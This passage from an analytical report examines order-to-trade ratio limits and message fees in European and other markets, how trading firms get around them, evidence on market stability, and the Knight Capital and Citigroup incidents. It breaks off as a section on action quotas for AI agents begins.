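RTS 9 does not prescribe a penalty. ESMA found that most venues handled breaches case by case. They usually rejected the excess orders automatically or contacted the firm to discuss a solution. If the problem continued, the firm normally received a written notice and might be fined. FESE added that a venue might temporarily exclude a member from trading.

A venue that calculates the ratio only at the end of a session cannot use it to stop a burst of messages. Some venues have added systems that warn members or slow them down as they approach the maximum. European venues must also have throttles, which act immediately.

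MiFID II also allows venues to charge more for orders that a firm cancels quickly and to charge higher fees to members that cancel many orders per trade. ESMA found that the vast majority of venues charged a penalty fee to members that exceeded a daily order-to-trade ratio, often with different thresholds for market makers. These venues did not vary their fees by how long an order had lasted. For many firms, the European rule therefore works much like the excess-message fees in other countries.

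An exemption from these fees that is intended to protect useful market making is risky if it has no upper limit. One national regulator told ESMA about a member that was exempt from the penalty for a high ratio and placed a very large volume of orders that it later cancelled. Regulators thought this fee structure could have led to disorderly trading.

### ESMA's proposal for common maximums

In December 2020, ESMA questioned whether such different limits gave traders equivalent protection across the EU. It proposed changing MiFID II so that ESMA could draft common maximums, with a separate one for each asset class. It invited comments until March 2021, and most respondents opposed the idea.

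FESE argued that a suitable maximum depends on a venue's capacity, its delays and the amount of data it produces, and that the same instrument may need different limits on different venues. Khomyn and Putniņš's study supports this. In their model, market makers have much higher ratios on exchanges with little trading. A common maximum that left a large exchange unaffected might therefore drive market makers away from a small one.

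FESE also warned that common maximums would be unfair while venues counted changes differently. This is a good reason to settle the counting rules first, but the objection no longer applies once venues count changes the same way.

FIA EPTA, which represents firms that trade with their own money, was more concerned about turbulent markets. Market makers change their quotes more often in such markets, so their ratios rise. If a venue enforces a fixed maximum every day, they may withdraw their quotes to avoid exceeding it, just when other traders most need them. FIA EPTA suggested that venues should still monitor the ratio in each session but assess violations monthly.

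That would distinguish a firm that regularly exceeds the maximum from one that had one hectic day. It would also excuse a firm that flooded the market once, unless the venue had a separate rule for extreme cases, as CME Group does. A maximum that rises automatically with volatility, like the limit in Eurex's fee, would deal with the problem more directly, although Eurex still had to adjust its formula by hand in 2022 and 2023.

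FIA EPTA knew of no system failure caused by heavy message traffic and took this as evidence that the existing ratio limits worked well. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) lists seven outages at European venues in 2020 and 2021. It gives causes including software faults and a cyberattack, and attributes none of the outages to members' order traffic. But throttles and spare capacity, rather than the ratio limits, may have prevented overloads. The absence of overloads is also weak evidence about whether the limits prevented excessive volatility, which was the European Commission's reason for calculating the ratio for each instrument.

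Most respondents had a commercial interest in the outcome. Exchanges earn money from the firms that send the most messages, and those firms want as few restrictions as possible. A few respondents supported common maximums, partly because they thought monitoring the ratio helped protect venues' systems.

### Why ESMA dropped the plan

ESMA withdrew the proposal in its final report of September 2021. It concluded that a good maximum depends on liquidity, the type of member and system capacity, which venues were better placed to judge. It also said that no significant shortcomings in the rule had emerged in the first years of MiFID II, and that the benefits of common requirements would not outweigh the costs. It decided not to harmonise the consequences of a breach either.

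However, ESMA warned venues not to use their freedom in a way that made the rule redundant. It said they should be able to show that their limits and procedures help to reduce unexecuted orders. A venue would probably find this hard to show if almost no firm approaches its maximum. FESE had described limits with a different aim, which was to leave regular trading alone.

ESMA was probably right to reject a single maximum ratio for each asset class, but its evidence that the existing limits worked was weak. It relied on reports of how often members exceeded the limits and on the opinions of venues and trading firms. ESMA could have tested the limits better by comparing the ratios of firms close to one venue's maximum with those of similar firms on a venue with a higher maximum. It could also have required venues to publish and explain their maximums, or prescribed a formula that allowed for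 each venue's share of trading. Either would have reduced the unexplained differences between venues without imposing the same limit everywhere.

### The rule in the EU and the UK today

The EU has kept the rule. A legal database lists the European Commission's regulation as applicable, with no known changes, and exchanges still have rules based on the ratio. For example, as of 27 July 2026, Börse Düsseldorf's rulebook, *Börsenordnung* (2026), has one section on the order-to-trade ratio and another on a fee for excessive usage.

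The United Kingdom retained RTS 9 when it left the EU. In May 2026, the British version had the same two formulas as the European Commission's regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, lists the counting rules in *Counting methodology for orders set out for each type*. These are also the same, except that pegged orders now follow the best price rather than the "European" best price. British authorities have had the power to modify the regulation since July 2023, so the two versions could diverge.

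### ESMA's 2026 briefing

ESMA's latest guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), concerns limits within trading firms rather than the order-to-trade ratio. It follows a review of firms' controls that ESMA and national regulators carried out after Nordic share prices suddenly crashed in 2022. The briefing is not binding, but it explains what regulators expect from firms under existing law.

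A firm that trades by algorithm should have a maximum message limit for each instrument it trades, along with limits on the price, value and volume of its orders. These controls also apply to market makers' quotes. The firm sets its own limits, but it must use a hard block, which stops any order that would exceed them. A trader cannot lift the block alone, and the firm's risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limits.

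ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which have lower thresholds and warn traders before they reach the hard limit. Firms should record how often each control stops or flags an order and revise the thresholds accordingly. Such records would help with the trouble venues have interpreting their own limits. If a control never triggers, its threshold may be too high. If it triggers every day, the threshold may be too low or a program may be faulty.

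The briefing also discusses firms that use machine learning to generate trading signals, which a conventional program then turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to consider the full range of signals the system might produce when they set their limits. Suppose a model changes its forecast five times a minute when a firm tests it, but 50 times a minute after the firm retrains it. The program that sends the orders has not changed, but it may now send ten times as many messages.

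ESMA suggests that firms retest an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning components, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a major, untested change. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and regulators should check whether firms consider their use of AI in their annual self-assessments. The EU's AI Act does not classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. For now, a firm whose orders depend on AI must meet the same message-limit requirements as any other algorithmic trading firm.

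## How trading firms get around ratio limits

A firm close to its maximum order-to-trade ratio can send fewer messages, as the rule intends. It can also make more trades, which lowers the ratio without reducing the load on the exchange's systems, and may increase it. Firms can also change which of their orders count toward the ratio, whose account they use and which exchange they trade on.

Firms have no reason to advertise these tactics, so there is little evidence about them. Some appear in studies or official notices. The wording of the rules would allow others, but nobody has shown that firms use them.

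| Response | What it exploits | Evidence | Counter-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting trades or adding tiny ones | Number of trades | Second-hand reports from electricity traders | Second ratio, by volume |
| Trading with oneself | Number and volume of trades | Predicted | Ban on wash trades |
| Using exempt orders | Which messages count | Documented in India | Narrower exemptions |
| Becoming a market maker | Who is exempt | Predicted | Exempting orders, not firms |
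| Using other firms' accounts | Whose messages count together | Predicted for ratios, documented for another purpose | Counting by client or owner |
| Timing trades, or stopping just below the limit | Period and threshold | Partly documented | Shorter periods, secret thresholds |
| Moving to another exchange | Where the limit applies | Suspected in electricity | Limits across all exchanges |

### Sending fewer useless updates

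The market maker in the previous section's example changed its quote 1,004 times, made 20 trades and had a ratio of 200. If it ignores the smallest price moves and changes its quote only 502 times, its count falls from 4,020 to 2,012 and its ratio to about 100. This is lawful, and the exchange wants it if the skipped changes were worth little. If they were worth more, the firm will trade at outdated prices more often and may widen its spread to compensate.

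Firms may adapt before a rule takes effect. The Government Office for Science study cites an April 2012 *Financial Times* report that fast traders were already sending fewer messages to American exchanges while new penalties there were still pending.

An exchange can encourage the same change without a ratio limit by making its ticks larger, so that small price moves no longer require a new quote. Firms then gain nothing from making extra trades. ESMA describes a French study of more than 500 securities after the EU introduced common tick sizes in 2018. Larger ticks were associated with longer-lasting orders, larger trades and lower order-to-trade ratios, though spreads widened slightly in the most active securities.

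### Turning 20 trades into 100

Suppose the market maker's 20 trades were for 500 shares each, and the exchange counts every partial fill of an order as a trade. A friendly firm that would have bought 500 shares at once now buys them in five lots of 100. The market maker has 100 trades without sending any more messages, and its ratio falls from 200 to

4,020 / 100 − 1 = 39.2

The exchange has to process 80 more orders from the other firm and 80 more trades. The ratio by volume, which the EU rule also limits, stays at 99 because the number of shares has not changed.

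Splitting orders helps the market maker only when those orders are almost certain to trade. If it split all of its own orders, replacing each quote with five smaller ones, it would have 100 trades but 20,100 counted messages, and its ratio would still be 200.

A firm can also add small trades that it would not otherwise have made. With *O* counted orders, *T* trades and a maximum ratio of *L*, it needs

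(*O* − (*L* + 1) × *T*) / *L*

extra trades if each takes one order. To bring its ratio from 200 down to 50, the market maker needs 60. If it buys 30 single shares at 10.02 and sells them at 10.00, it loses 60 cents before trading fees. The same formula works for volume, with shares in place of orders and trades. Bringing that ratio from 99 to 50 takes 9,800 shares and costs at least 98 euros, and more if the purchases move the price. A volume limit therefore makes this tactic about 160 times as expensive, but still affordable.

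The volume ratio also hurts honest firms. A market maker that offered ten times as many shares in every quote but still traded only 10,000 would have a volume ratio of 999 and be penalised for providing depth, which Milan seems to have lost under its fee. Oslo's rules on tiny trades and partial fills stop the splitting directly, but they give a market maker credit for only one trade when its large order serves five small investors.

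The best evidence that firms get around ratio limits comes from electricity trading. Europe's power exchanges share a system, the Single Intraday Coupling (SIDC), in which companies trade power shortly before delivery. Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, reports in *Ensuring SIDC Continuous Trading Stability Through Effective and Fair Corrective Measures* (2026) that participants said they had responded to earlier ratio limits by placing very small orders, for example for 0.1 megawatt-hours. This lowered their ratios but greatly increased the number of orders and trades. Nord Pool opposes ratio limits and gives no figures, so its account suggests that the tactic is real but doesn't show how common it is.

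### A fee that five trades could remove

Until the end of September 2026, firms could reduce their message fees unusually sharply at the European Energy Exchange in Leipzig by making a few extra trades. According to EEX (2026), the exchange allowed 60,000 counted messages per trade in power derivatives. It charged for a firm's average excess per trade rather than its total excess. A firm with 300,000 counted messages owed 6,300 euros if it made one trade, 1,800 if it made two and nothing if it made five.

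Since 1 October, the exchange has charged a flat 2,000 euros for each product in which a firm breaches its ratio on a given day. That ratio uses the number of contracts ordered, as EEX's *Implementation Regulation of the Order Transaction Ratio* (2025) explains. This should make tiny trades less useful, but the limits are very loose. If each of the 300,000 messages was for 10 contracts, the firm ordered 3 million. The limit for power derivatives is 500,000, so six traded contracts would be enough. (The rules are unclear about whether one trade of six contracts would do or the firm would need six trades.)

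EEX also charges for messages above 1.7 million a day, whatever the firm's ratio in each product. A firm that sends 3.5 million would owe 33,000 euros, but EEX waives the charge if the firm's order-to-trade ratio is at most 2,000. If EEX calculates that ratio by dividing messages by trades, the firm can avoid the whole charge by making 1,750 trades. Beyond 3.5 million messages, extra trades no longer help. This makes the message limit a stronger defence against trade-splitting than the ratio, but it can also penalise a firm that is simply busy, so EEX raises the limit for market makers by up to 3.25 million messages.

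### Trading with oneself

A firm that controls two accounts can trade between them without paying the spread. This would lower both ratios, since the trades can be as large as the firm likes. But regulators prohibit these wash trades, which give others a false impression of supply, demand and price.

Romania's energy regulator has enforced the ban in electricity trading. It fined four companies for selling the same amount of power back and forth at different prices in early 2021, according to an official notice republished by Mondo Visione. One of them, Freepoint Commodities Europe, had to pay about 4.6 million euros. The case concerned false signals to the market, and nothing in the notice suggests that the companies were trying to lower an order-to-trade ratio.

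Public cases that identify a ratio limit as a firm's motive for trading with itself are hard to find. Such trades may be rare, or regulators may see no need to prove the motive when the trades are illegal anyway. Tiny trades with unrelated traders are harder to challenge because both sides really do exchange something.

The ban also burdens honest firms slightly. Two independent trading desks in a large firm may accidentally place orders that would trade with each other. If the firm prevents this by cancelling one desk's order, it adds a cancellation to its count and loses a trade.

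### Orders and firms that escape the count

Traders can also make more of their messages exempt. Under India's 2012 fee, they seem to have done this by moving orders closer to the last price. Moving orders closer helps other traders only if the orders stay open long enough to trade.

An exchange that exempts some types of orders cannot anticipate every way firms will exploit the exemptions. On Eurex, for example, firms started sending orders and then turned them into harmless requests partway through. An exchange can count all incoming traffic instead, but this also penalizes market makers for changing their orders to protect themselves from adverse selection.

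Market-maker status helps a firm even more than using an exempt order type. In ESMA's survey, the lowest limit for market makers was 10,000 orders per trade, twice the highest limit for anyone else. A firm could sign up as a market maker, meet its minimum obligations and use the higher limit for other business. It is not known whether any firm has done this because of a ratio limit.

Exchanges differ in how much they exempt. EEX's ratio limit does not apply to firms whose orders "also serve" to meet quoting obligations, which could cover a firm's other orders too. India's narrower exemption covers only designated firms' market-making orders. Orders under liquidity enhancement schemes, which reward traders for adding to the order book, still count, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi revises order to trade ratio framework for algo trading*. The narrower exemption leaves less room for abuse,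 but it requires the exchange to distinguish a firm's market-making orders from the rest, and it gives no relief to firms that make markets without being designated.

### Using someone else's trades

Splitting business between two members helps a firm avoid a limit only if the rule exempts small senders, because the split leaves the ratio unchanged. If the market maker sends half of its messages and makes half of its trades through a second member, each member has 2,010 counted messages, 10 trades and a ratio of 200, the same as before. The Government Office for Science study noted that Nasdaq's 2012 fee would apply only to firms sending over a million orders a day. A firm with 1.6 million could have avoided the fee by sending 800,000 through each of two members.

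Combining business with a broker is more useful. Suppose a broker enters 250,000 orders a day for investors and makes 50,000 trades, or 5 orders per trade. A trading firm with 4 million orders and 1,000 trades a day, or 4,000 orders per trade, becomes its client. Together they have about 83 orders per trade, which is below the 100 that Milan allowed. The study found that the exchanges it examined would count a member's own orders and its clients' orders together, so this should have worked.

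Exchanges can prevent firms from getting around limits by spreading orders across accounts if they count orders by client. India's National Stock Exchange does this in a separate surveillance scheme, described in its *Order Based Surveillance Measure*. The exchange flags an account in a particular security if it changes its orders very often, has a high order-to-trade ratio by value, and makes many changes that do not improve its orders' place in the queue. If an account collects more than 99 flags in 20 trading days, the exchanges stop its owner from trading shares and share derivatives for the first 15 minutes of the next day. They identify the owner by tax number, so the owner cannot avoid the suspension by opening an account with another broker or moving to another exchange.

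The scheme can heavily penalize a trader whose program malfunctions once. In the exchange's example, an account collects 89 flags in one day, which takes its total to 102. It collects no more flags for over two weeks, but the block grows to two hours a day because the old flags still count. The owner loses 21 hours of trading over 14 days and cannot close open positions during the blocks. An ordinary trader who keeps lowering the price of a buy order after bad news also risks collecting flags, because these changes worsen the order's place in the queue. NSE exempts designated market makers, but only in the securities for which they have that role.

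Firms have used other companies' identities in electricity trading, though not to lower a ratio. ACER's *REMIT breach Spanish energy regulator fines Neuro Energía y Gestión* reports a fine of 1 million euros. (ACER is the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators.) In 125 trading sessions, Neuro Energía y Gestión used the digital certificates of 34 other market participants to enter and withdraw orders it did not mean to trade. It wanted to control the queue for selling power to France. An exchange that counted messages by member would have counted these orders as coming from 35 separate firms.

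Two related Spanish cases are closer to the usual idea of quote stuffing than the American layering case. Spain's energy regulator fined Gesternova 6 million euros and Axpo Iberia 1.5 million, according to ACER's *REMIT breaches Spanish energy regulator fines Gesternova SA*. The companies kept other participants' orders out of the queue, so their own sell orders were first in line when capacity to France became available. The regulator called this quote stuffing, which ACER defines partly by its purpose, such as slowing others down or hiding one's own strategy. An order-to-trade ratio could have drawn attention to the companies, but it would not have established that purpose. A daily limit would not have stopped them from getting to the front of the queue at the start of a session.

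### Watching the clock and the threshold

If an exchange calculates the ratio only at the end of the day, a firm has until the close to bring it back under the cap. If the ratio is monthly, the firm has even longer. It can send a burst of messages in the morning and work out in the late afternoon how many small trades it needs. That is a prediction, but European exchanges have said that firms often monitor their own messages to avoid a breach.

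At the other extreme, the Government Office for Science study suggested that an exchange could enforce the ratio continuously, imposing a small penalty whenever a firm entered a set number of orders without a trade. This would stop firms from offsetting a burst of orders with later trades. But it could also penalize market makers in rarely traded shares, who may have to change their prices hundreds of times before a customer arrives.

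A firm that knows the limit can also stay just below it every day. This is lawful and may be what the exchange intended. It becomes a problem when the limit is high enough to allow a harmful burst. India's exchange keeps the thresholds of its surveillance scheme secret, so a firm cannot plan around them as easily, but honest firms also cannot test a new program against the rule before using it. A patient firm might still find the thresholds by trial and error, because the exchange tells brokers at the end of each day which clients it has flagged.

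### Moving orders to another exchange

If one exchange limits the ratio, firms can send their orders to another. There was no clear sign of this in Milan, where depth also fell across all exchanges combined. Similarly, ESMA observed that little trading moved elsewhere during exchange outages in 2020, apparently because algorithms relied on prices from the main market.

Moving to another exchange should be easier in electricity because the exchanges share a system, so an order entered through one can reach buyers and sellers on the others. After a serious incident in the shared system on 6 September 2025, Nord Pool took measures that cut its traffic by 2.5 to 3 million orders a day. Total traffic fell at first but soon returned to its previous level and kept growing. Nord Pool thinks firms may have moved their orders to its competitors, but says the cause needs more investigation. The other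 exchanges could also have grown for unrelated reasons.

The power exchanges and grid operators have been considering a ratio limit for each exchange, according to *Status of Corrective Measures* by the NEMO Committee, which represents the exchanges. Nord Pool objects that firms would still move orders between exchanges even if every exchange had the same limit.

Suppose two exchanges each have a limit of 30 orders per trade. The first handles 10 million orders and 200,000 trades, or 50 orders per trade. The second handles 4 million orders and 400,000 trades, or 10 orders per trade. If firms move 4 million orders from the first exchange to the second, the ratios become 30 and 20. Both are now within the limit, but the total is still 14 million orders.

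This works because the two exchanges together have only 23 orders per trade. If their combined ratio were above 30, moving orders between them could not bring both within the limit. Nord Pool is therefore right that firms could use up spare room on other exchanges, but a common limit would still cap the combined ratio. The real system has a similar ratio. The NEMO Committee (2025) reports that it handled an average of about 30 million orders a day and 55,000 trades an hour in October 2025, which is also about 23 orders per trade.

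Nord Pool's other, more serious objection is that the growing number of trades is what slows the system down, especially at busy times. If so, a ratio limit rewards firms for adding to the load. A limit on each company's messages per second, which the exchanges are also studying, would avoid this. Nord Pool proposes 50 a second during peaks, falling to 20 if necessary, but only after trying other measures. Seven companies sending 50 messages a second around the clock would produce the system's entire daily traffic, so this limit would control peaks rather than the total. Companies could also get around it by using other participants' accounts, as in the Spanish case.

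Nord Pool's first choice is to publish fewer price levels. It estimates that showing 20 instead of 50 would remove about 35% of order book updates. But OKTE, the Slovak electricity market operator, reports in *Current Status of SIDC Corrective Measures Preparation* (2026) that a cut from 100 levels to 50 brought no conclusive improvement. The exchanges planned to restore all 100 in June 2026 and arranged for companies to test a larger tick over the summer, 10 cents per megawatt-hour instead of 1 cent.

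In May, the ratio limit was still under analysis. The NEMO Committee (2026) reports that a new version of the shared system went live on 11 June and ran faster in its first days. The exchanges and grid operators were still discussing which limits to apply if the system slowed down again.

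## Whether message limits made markets more stable

Supporters claim that message limits reduce the number of messages, reduce quote stuffing, and make crashes rarer or milder. Only the first claim has much direct evidence, and a drop in messages does not by itself make a market more stable. Traders sent fewer messages after Canada's fee began, and order-to-trade ratios fell after Italy's fee and India's first fee, although other causes may have contributed.

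### Quote stuffing before and after a limit

The main studies of the Canadian, Italian, Norwegian and Indian fees measured averages, and none of them counted stuffing episodes before and after the fee. Brief bursts hardly affect averages. The Toronto sample had 20 million messages a day before the fee, so ten bursts of 12,000 messages each would have been only 0.6% of a day's total.

The closest available evidence on stability comes from the United States. Gao and Mizrach's count of bursts on Nasdaq peaked at 917 a day in 2011 and fell to about 200 a day from 2013 to 2016. Nasdaq introduced its fee in June 2012, so the timing is consistent with the fee reducing bursts. However, Nasdaq later said that the fee had not deterred inefficient orders. The decline could also reflect the market access rule, which took effect in 2011, or the end of that year's unusual market turbulence.

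Gao and Mizrach's method of counting bursts could also explain part of the fall. Their threshold rises with the usual variation in a share's fast cancellations, so more erratic ordinary traffic would lower the count even if the bursts stayed the same. If the standard deviation in the earlier example rose from 20 to 40, a minute would need 1,220 fast cancellations to qualify instead of 620.

A better test would count bursts in Milan's shares and in similar shares elsewhere, before and after April 2012. Linking the bursts to abuse would take more detailed data. The Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), the report of the British government's Foresight project, notes that researchers cannot get data good enough to identify market abuse. Three studies for the project found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased abuse,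 but they did not focus on abuse during continuous trading, which is when quote stuffing would occur.

### Too few crashes to count

Crashes are so rare that a few months of data provide little evidence about them. Suppose a market has one crash a year on average and a fee halves that rate. The chance of a three-month period without a crash rises only from 78% to 88%, so a crash-free three months after the fee would be weak evidence that it worked.

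Ordinary volatility is easier to measure than the risk of a rare crash. It fell after both Indian fees took effect, did not change significantly in Norway, and rose in Italy relative to Germany. But a market can have small price swings on most days and still crash occasionally.

### Crashes in an artificial market

A simulation can produce as many crashes as a researcher needs. Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016), in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, simulated trading in one share by slow and fast traders. They ran each version of the market 50 times, for 1,200 simulated minutes each time. Every minute proceeds as follows:

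1. Some of the slow traders enter orders. They either follow the latest price trend or bet that the price will return to the share's underlying value, and they tend to switch to whichever strategy has been more profitable.
2. Each fast trader enters an order if the last price change exceeded that trader's own threshold. The trader buys or sells with equal probability, at a price slightly beyond the best offer on the other side.
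3. The fast traders calculate the profit they would make from the orders now in the book, and cancel if they expect a loss.
4. The exchange matches the remaining orders. Unfilled ones stay in the book until they expire.

A cancellation fee changes the third step. If the fee is *c* per share and the order is for *D* shares, a fast trader cancels only if the expected loss is greater than *c* × *D*. With a fee of 1 cent a share, the trader would keep an order for 100 shares unless the expected loss was more than 1 euro.

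Jacob Leal and Napoletano define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Their simulations produced no flash crashes when only slow traders were present, and an average of 4.6 per run with fast traders. During a crash, about 83% of the fast traders' sell orders traded against buy orders already waiting, compared with 11% in normal times.

Fast traders also helped prices recover. A large fall prompted many of them to trade, and their orders were split about evenly between buying and selling. They removed their old orders quickly, so prices from the crash did not stay in the book for long.

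| Policy for fast traders | Volatility | Crashes per run | Minutes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Cancellation fee of 0.01% | 0.006 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| Cancellation fee of 0.1% | 0.006 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Cancellation fee of 1% | 0.007 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Orders must stay for 5 minutes | 0.005 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| Orders must stay for 20 minutes | 0.007 | 1.0 | 26.3 |
| Orders must stay for 40 minutes | 0.002 | None | |

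In the fee experiments in the table, unfilled orders expired without charge after 20 minutes. The fees made crashes rarer but longer, because traders left orders in the book near crash prices. With the lowest fee, the market spent about 38 minutes of each run in a crash, compared with 33 minutes without a fee.

When orders expired after one minute instead of 20, the fee seems to have made crashes more common. The average number of crashes rose from 4.7 without a fee to 7.0 with a 1% fee. Jacob Leal and Napoletano say the fee made no significant difference in this case, but the increase is almost three times its standard error. When orders never expired, so traders had to pay to withdraw any order, a 1% fee eliminated crashes.

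The results for minimum resting times, which forbid traders to cancel an order for a set period, depend partly on the definition of a crash, which excludes a price fall that takes 31 minutes to recover. With a resting time of 20 minutes, the average crash lasted 26.3 minutes, so longer resting times may have pushed some crashes past the cutoff. However, volatility with a resting time of 40 minutes was as low as in the market without fast traders, which suggests that most of the price falls did disappear.

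Jacob Leal and Napoletano also tested circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when the price moves too far. When the exchange stopped trading for five minutes after a 5% move, the average crash lasted 13.3 minutes. When it stopped trading before a trade could move the price by 5%, there were no crashes. The second result is nearly true by definition, since the halt prevents the 5% fall that defines a crash.

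The model is a poor guide to the size of any real effect. It produces 4.6 crashes per run, or about two in every 8.5-hour trading day. Its fast traders bet on price movements and do not make markets, although most orders from real high-frequency traders come from market making. This may be why the fee narrowed spreads in the simulation, while spreads widened in Canada. The shortest resting time in the model is one minute, whereas about half of American quotes in 2018 lasted less than half a second.

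The model has no gateway that messages can overload, so it cannot show whether a fee prevents congestion or quote stuffing. Jacob Leal and Napoletano did not simulate a throttle or a ratio cap. They show that rapid cancellation can contribute to both a crash and the recovery. *Rock around the Clock* (2014), which presented an earlier version of the model, also found that higher cancellation rates led to more volatility and more flash crashes.

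### The Foresight project's assessment

The Foresight project, which involved more than 150 academics and other experts, found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility, but concluded that computer trading could cause serious instability in certain circumstances. For example, one program's sales may lower the price and cause other programs to sell.

The Government Office for Science described order-to-trade ratio limits as "a blunt instrument" that might reduce manipulation but also restrict useful trading. It thought explicit fees on excessive messages, together with better surveillance, might be preferable. It was also sceptical of minimum resting times, because they would stop market makers from withdrawing outdated offers. It supported circuit breakers and thought those that act before a trade might work particularly well.

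This assessment dates from October 2012, before most of the research on message fees. The preference for fees over ratio limits now looks less well supported. Canada's charge on every message widened spreads, while Oslo's ratio-based fee did no visible harm. Which orders a rule exempts may matter more than whether it charges by message or by ratio.

The project's concern about resting times still seems reasonable. Jacob Leal and Napoletano's simulation leaves out the market makers who would bear the cost, so it cannot show that the cost is small.

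### Knight Capital's runaway orders

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million when a faulty program flooded the market with orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting on some new customer orders switched it back on.

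The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted those shares and not retested the code. The server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

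Knight's error would not have shown up in its order-to-trade ratio. Its router sent more than 4 million orders, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a summary on a University of New South Wales website. Knight sent about one order per trade, which is a ratio of roughly zero under the EU formula. A fee based on the ratio would not have helped either, because Milan's allowance of 100 orders per trade would have given Knight 400 million free orders for 4 million mistaken trades.

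A throttle might have helped, depending on how the exchanges applied it. Knight sent about 1,500 orders a second on average. Spread evenly over ten sessions, that would have been about 150 a second for each, within Euronext's current maximum of 200 for a standard share-trading session. A limit of 500 a second for the whole firm would have prevented about two-thirds of the orders, but Knight could still have made over a million unwanted trades. A much tighter limit might have blocked Knight's ordinary business, because the firm normally handled about a tenth of American share trading.

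A check inside the firm would have been more effective. The SEC criticises Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it. The router sent about 19,000 orders for each of the 212 customer orders. A cap of 100 per customer order would have limited the total to 21,200, about 0.5% of the actual number. European firms must now limit how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy, which could stop a similar failure.

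Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. Slowing the orders would have given staff more time to react, though they might not have used it well. They had overlooked 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened. Later they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run the faulty old code too.

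The market access rule already required brokers to block erroneous orders when this happened, but Knight had not put adequate controls at the point where it sent orders to the exchanges. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### The Nordic flash crash of May 2022

The EU's order-to-trade ratio rule had been in force for more than four years when share prices fell in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe on 2 May 2022. An index of European shares outside the United Kingdom dropped just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a mistaken sale by Citigroup's London trading company that coincided with the fall.

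A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, each worth about $7,684. The trader checked the total value in a field that was set to multiply the number of units by the previous day's closing price. That price was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead and displayed −58 million, which looked right to the trader.

| Stage | Value |
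|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Remaining after blocks on individual orders | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by the algorithm's controls | $163 billion |
| Sold on exchanges | $1.4 billion |

The system displayed 711 warnings in one window, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The trader overrode every warning that the system let traders override. The algorithm then began selling the shares in small pieces. The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders about 14 minutes after placing them.

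The main failure was the lack of a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013 and set it at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concludes that a similar block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far, but loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and never reviewed it.

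One of Citigroup's controls was a message limit, which suspended orders if the algorithm sent messages too quickly. It seems to have caused most of the suspensions, because the FCA attributes 226 of them to the message rate. The limit therefore probably prevented a much larger sale, though it did not stop the first $1.4 billion. It might have done more if staff had seen the alerts, but a monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the British regulator responsible for the soundness of banks. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

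The EU ratio rule was unlikely to catch the mistake. The algorithm was sending orders meant to trade, so Citigroup's ratio by number was probably normal. The ratio by volume would not have revealed the $189 billion either, because the exchanges saw only the small pieces the algorithm had sent so far.

After the incident, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit for baskets in London. The limit would stop another $444 billion order, but it is almost three times the amount that Citigroup sold during the crash. A second new block may be more useful for smaller mistakes. It stops an order for more than 95% of the shares that normally trade in a day, so the limit depends on how much the market can absorb. The FCA says this block would also have stopped the entire basket.

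### Which kinds of instability each device can reach

The three devices work best against problems that involve too many messages. They do little about mistaken orders that are executed, unless a message limit happens to slow those orders down.

| Source of instability | Throttle | Excess-message fee | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst that overloads a gateway | Can stop most of it | May discourage repetition, but charges afterwards | Too late if calculated daily |
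| Quote stuffing | Limits bursts, but a firm may use several sessions | May discourage it if very short-lived orders count | May discourage it, but a firm can add trades |
| Runaway program whose orders trade | Can slow it, especially with a limit for the whole firm | Little effect if trades earn free messages | No effect |
| Huge order split into small pieces | May slow it if the pieces arrive quickly | Little effect | Little effect |
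| Market makers leaving during turbulence | Can make it worse | Can make it worse | Can make it worse |

None of these measures can make a market maker keep trading. The Government Office for Science warned that high-frequency traders typically have little capital and no duty to trade when markets are under stress. A market maker that reaches its message limit has another reason to withdraw its quotes. Exchanges can raise the limit automatically when volatility rises, but this also lets a malfunctioning program send more messages. A circuit breaker suits this problem better because it pauses trading while firms check their prices and return to the market.

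## Limits on how often AI agents may act

Many online services set action quotas, which limit how many actions one AI agent may take in a given period. Most of these quotas resemble the throttles on exchanges. But an exchange can identify its members and receives every order in a standard form. Services that deal with agents often lack these advantages, so the same kind of limit may be easier to avoid or may count the wrong thing.

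### Limits in use in 2026

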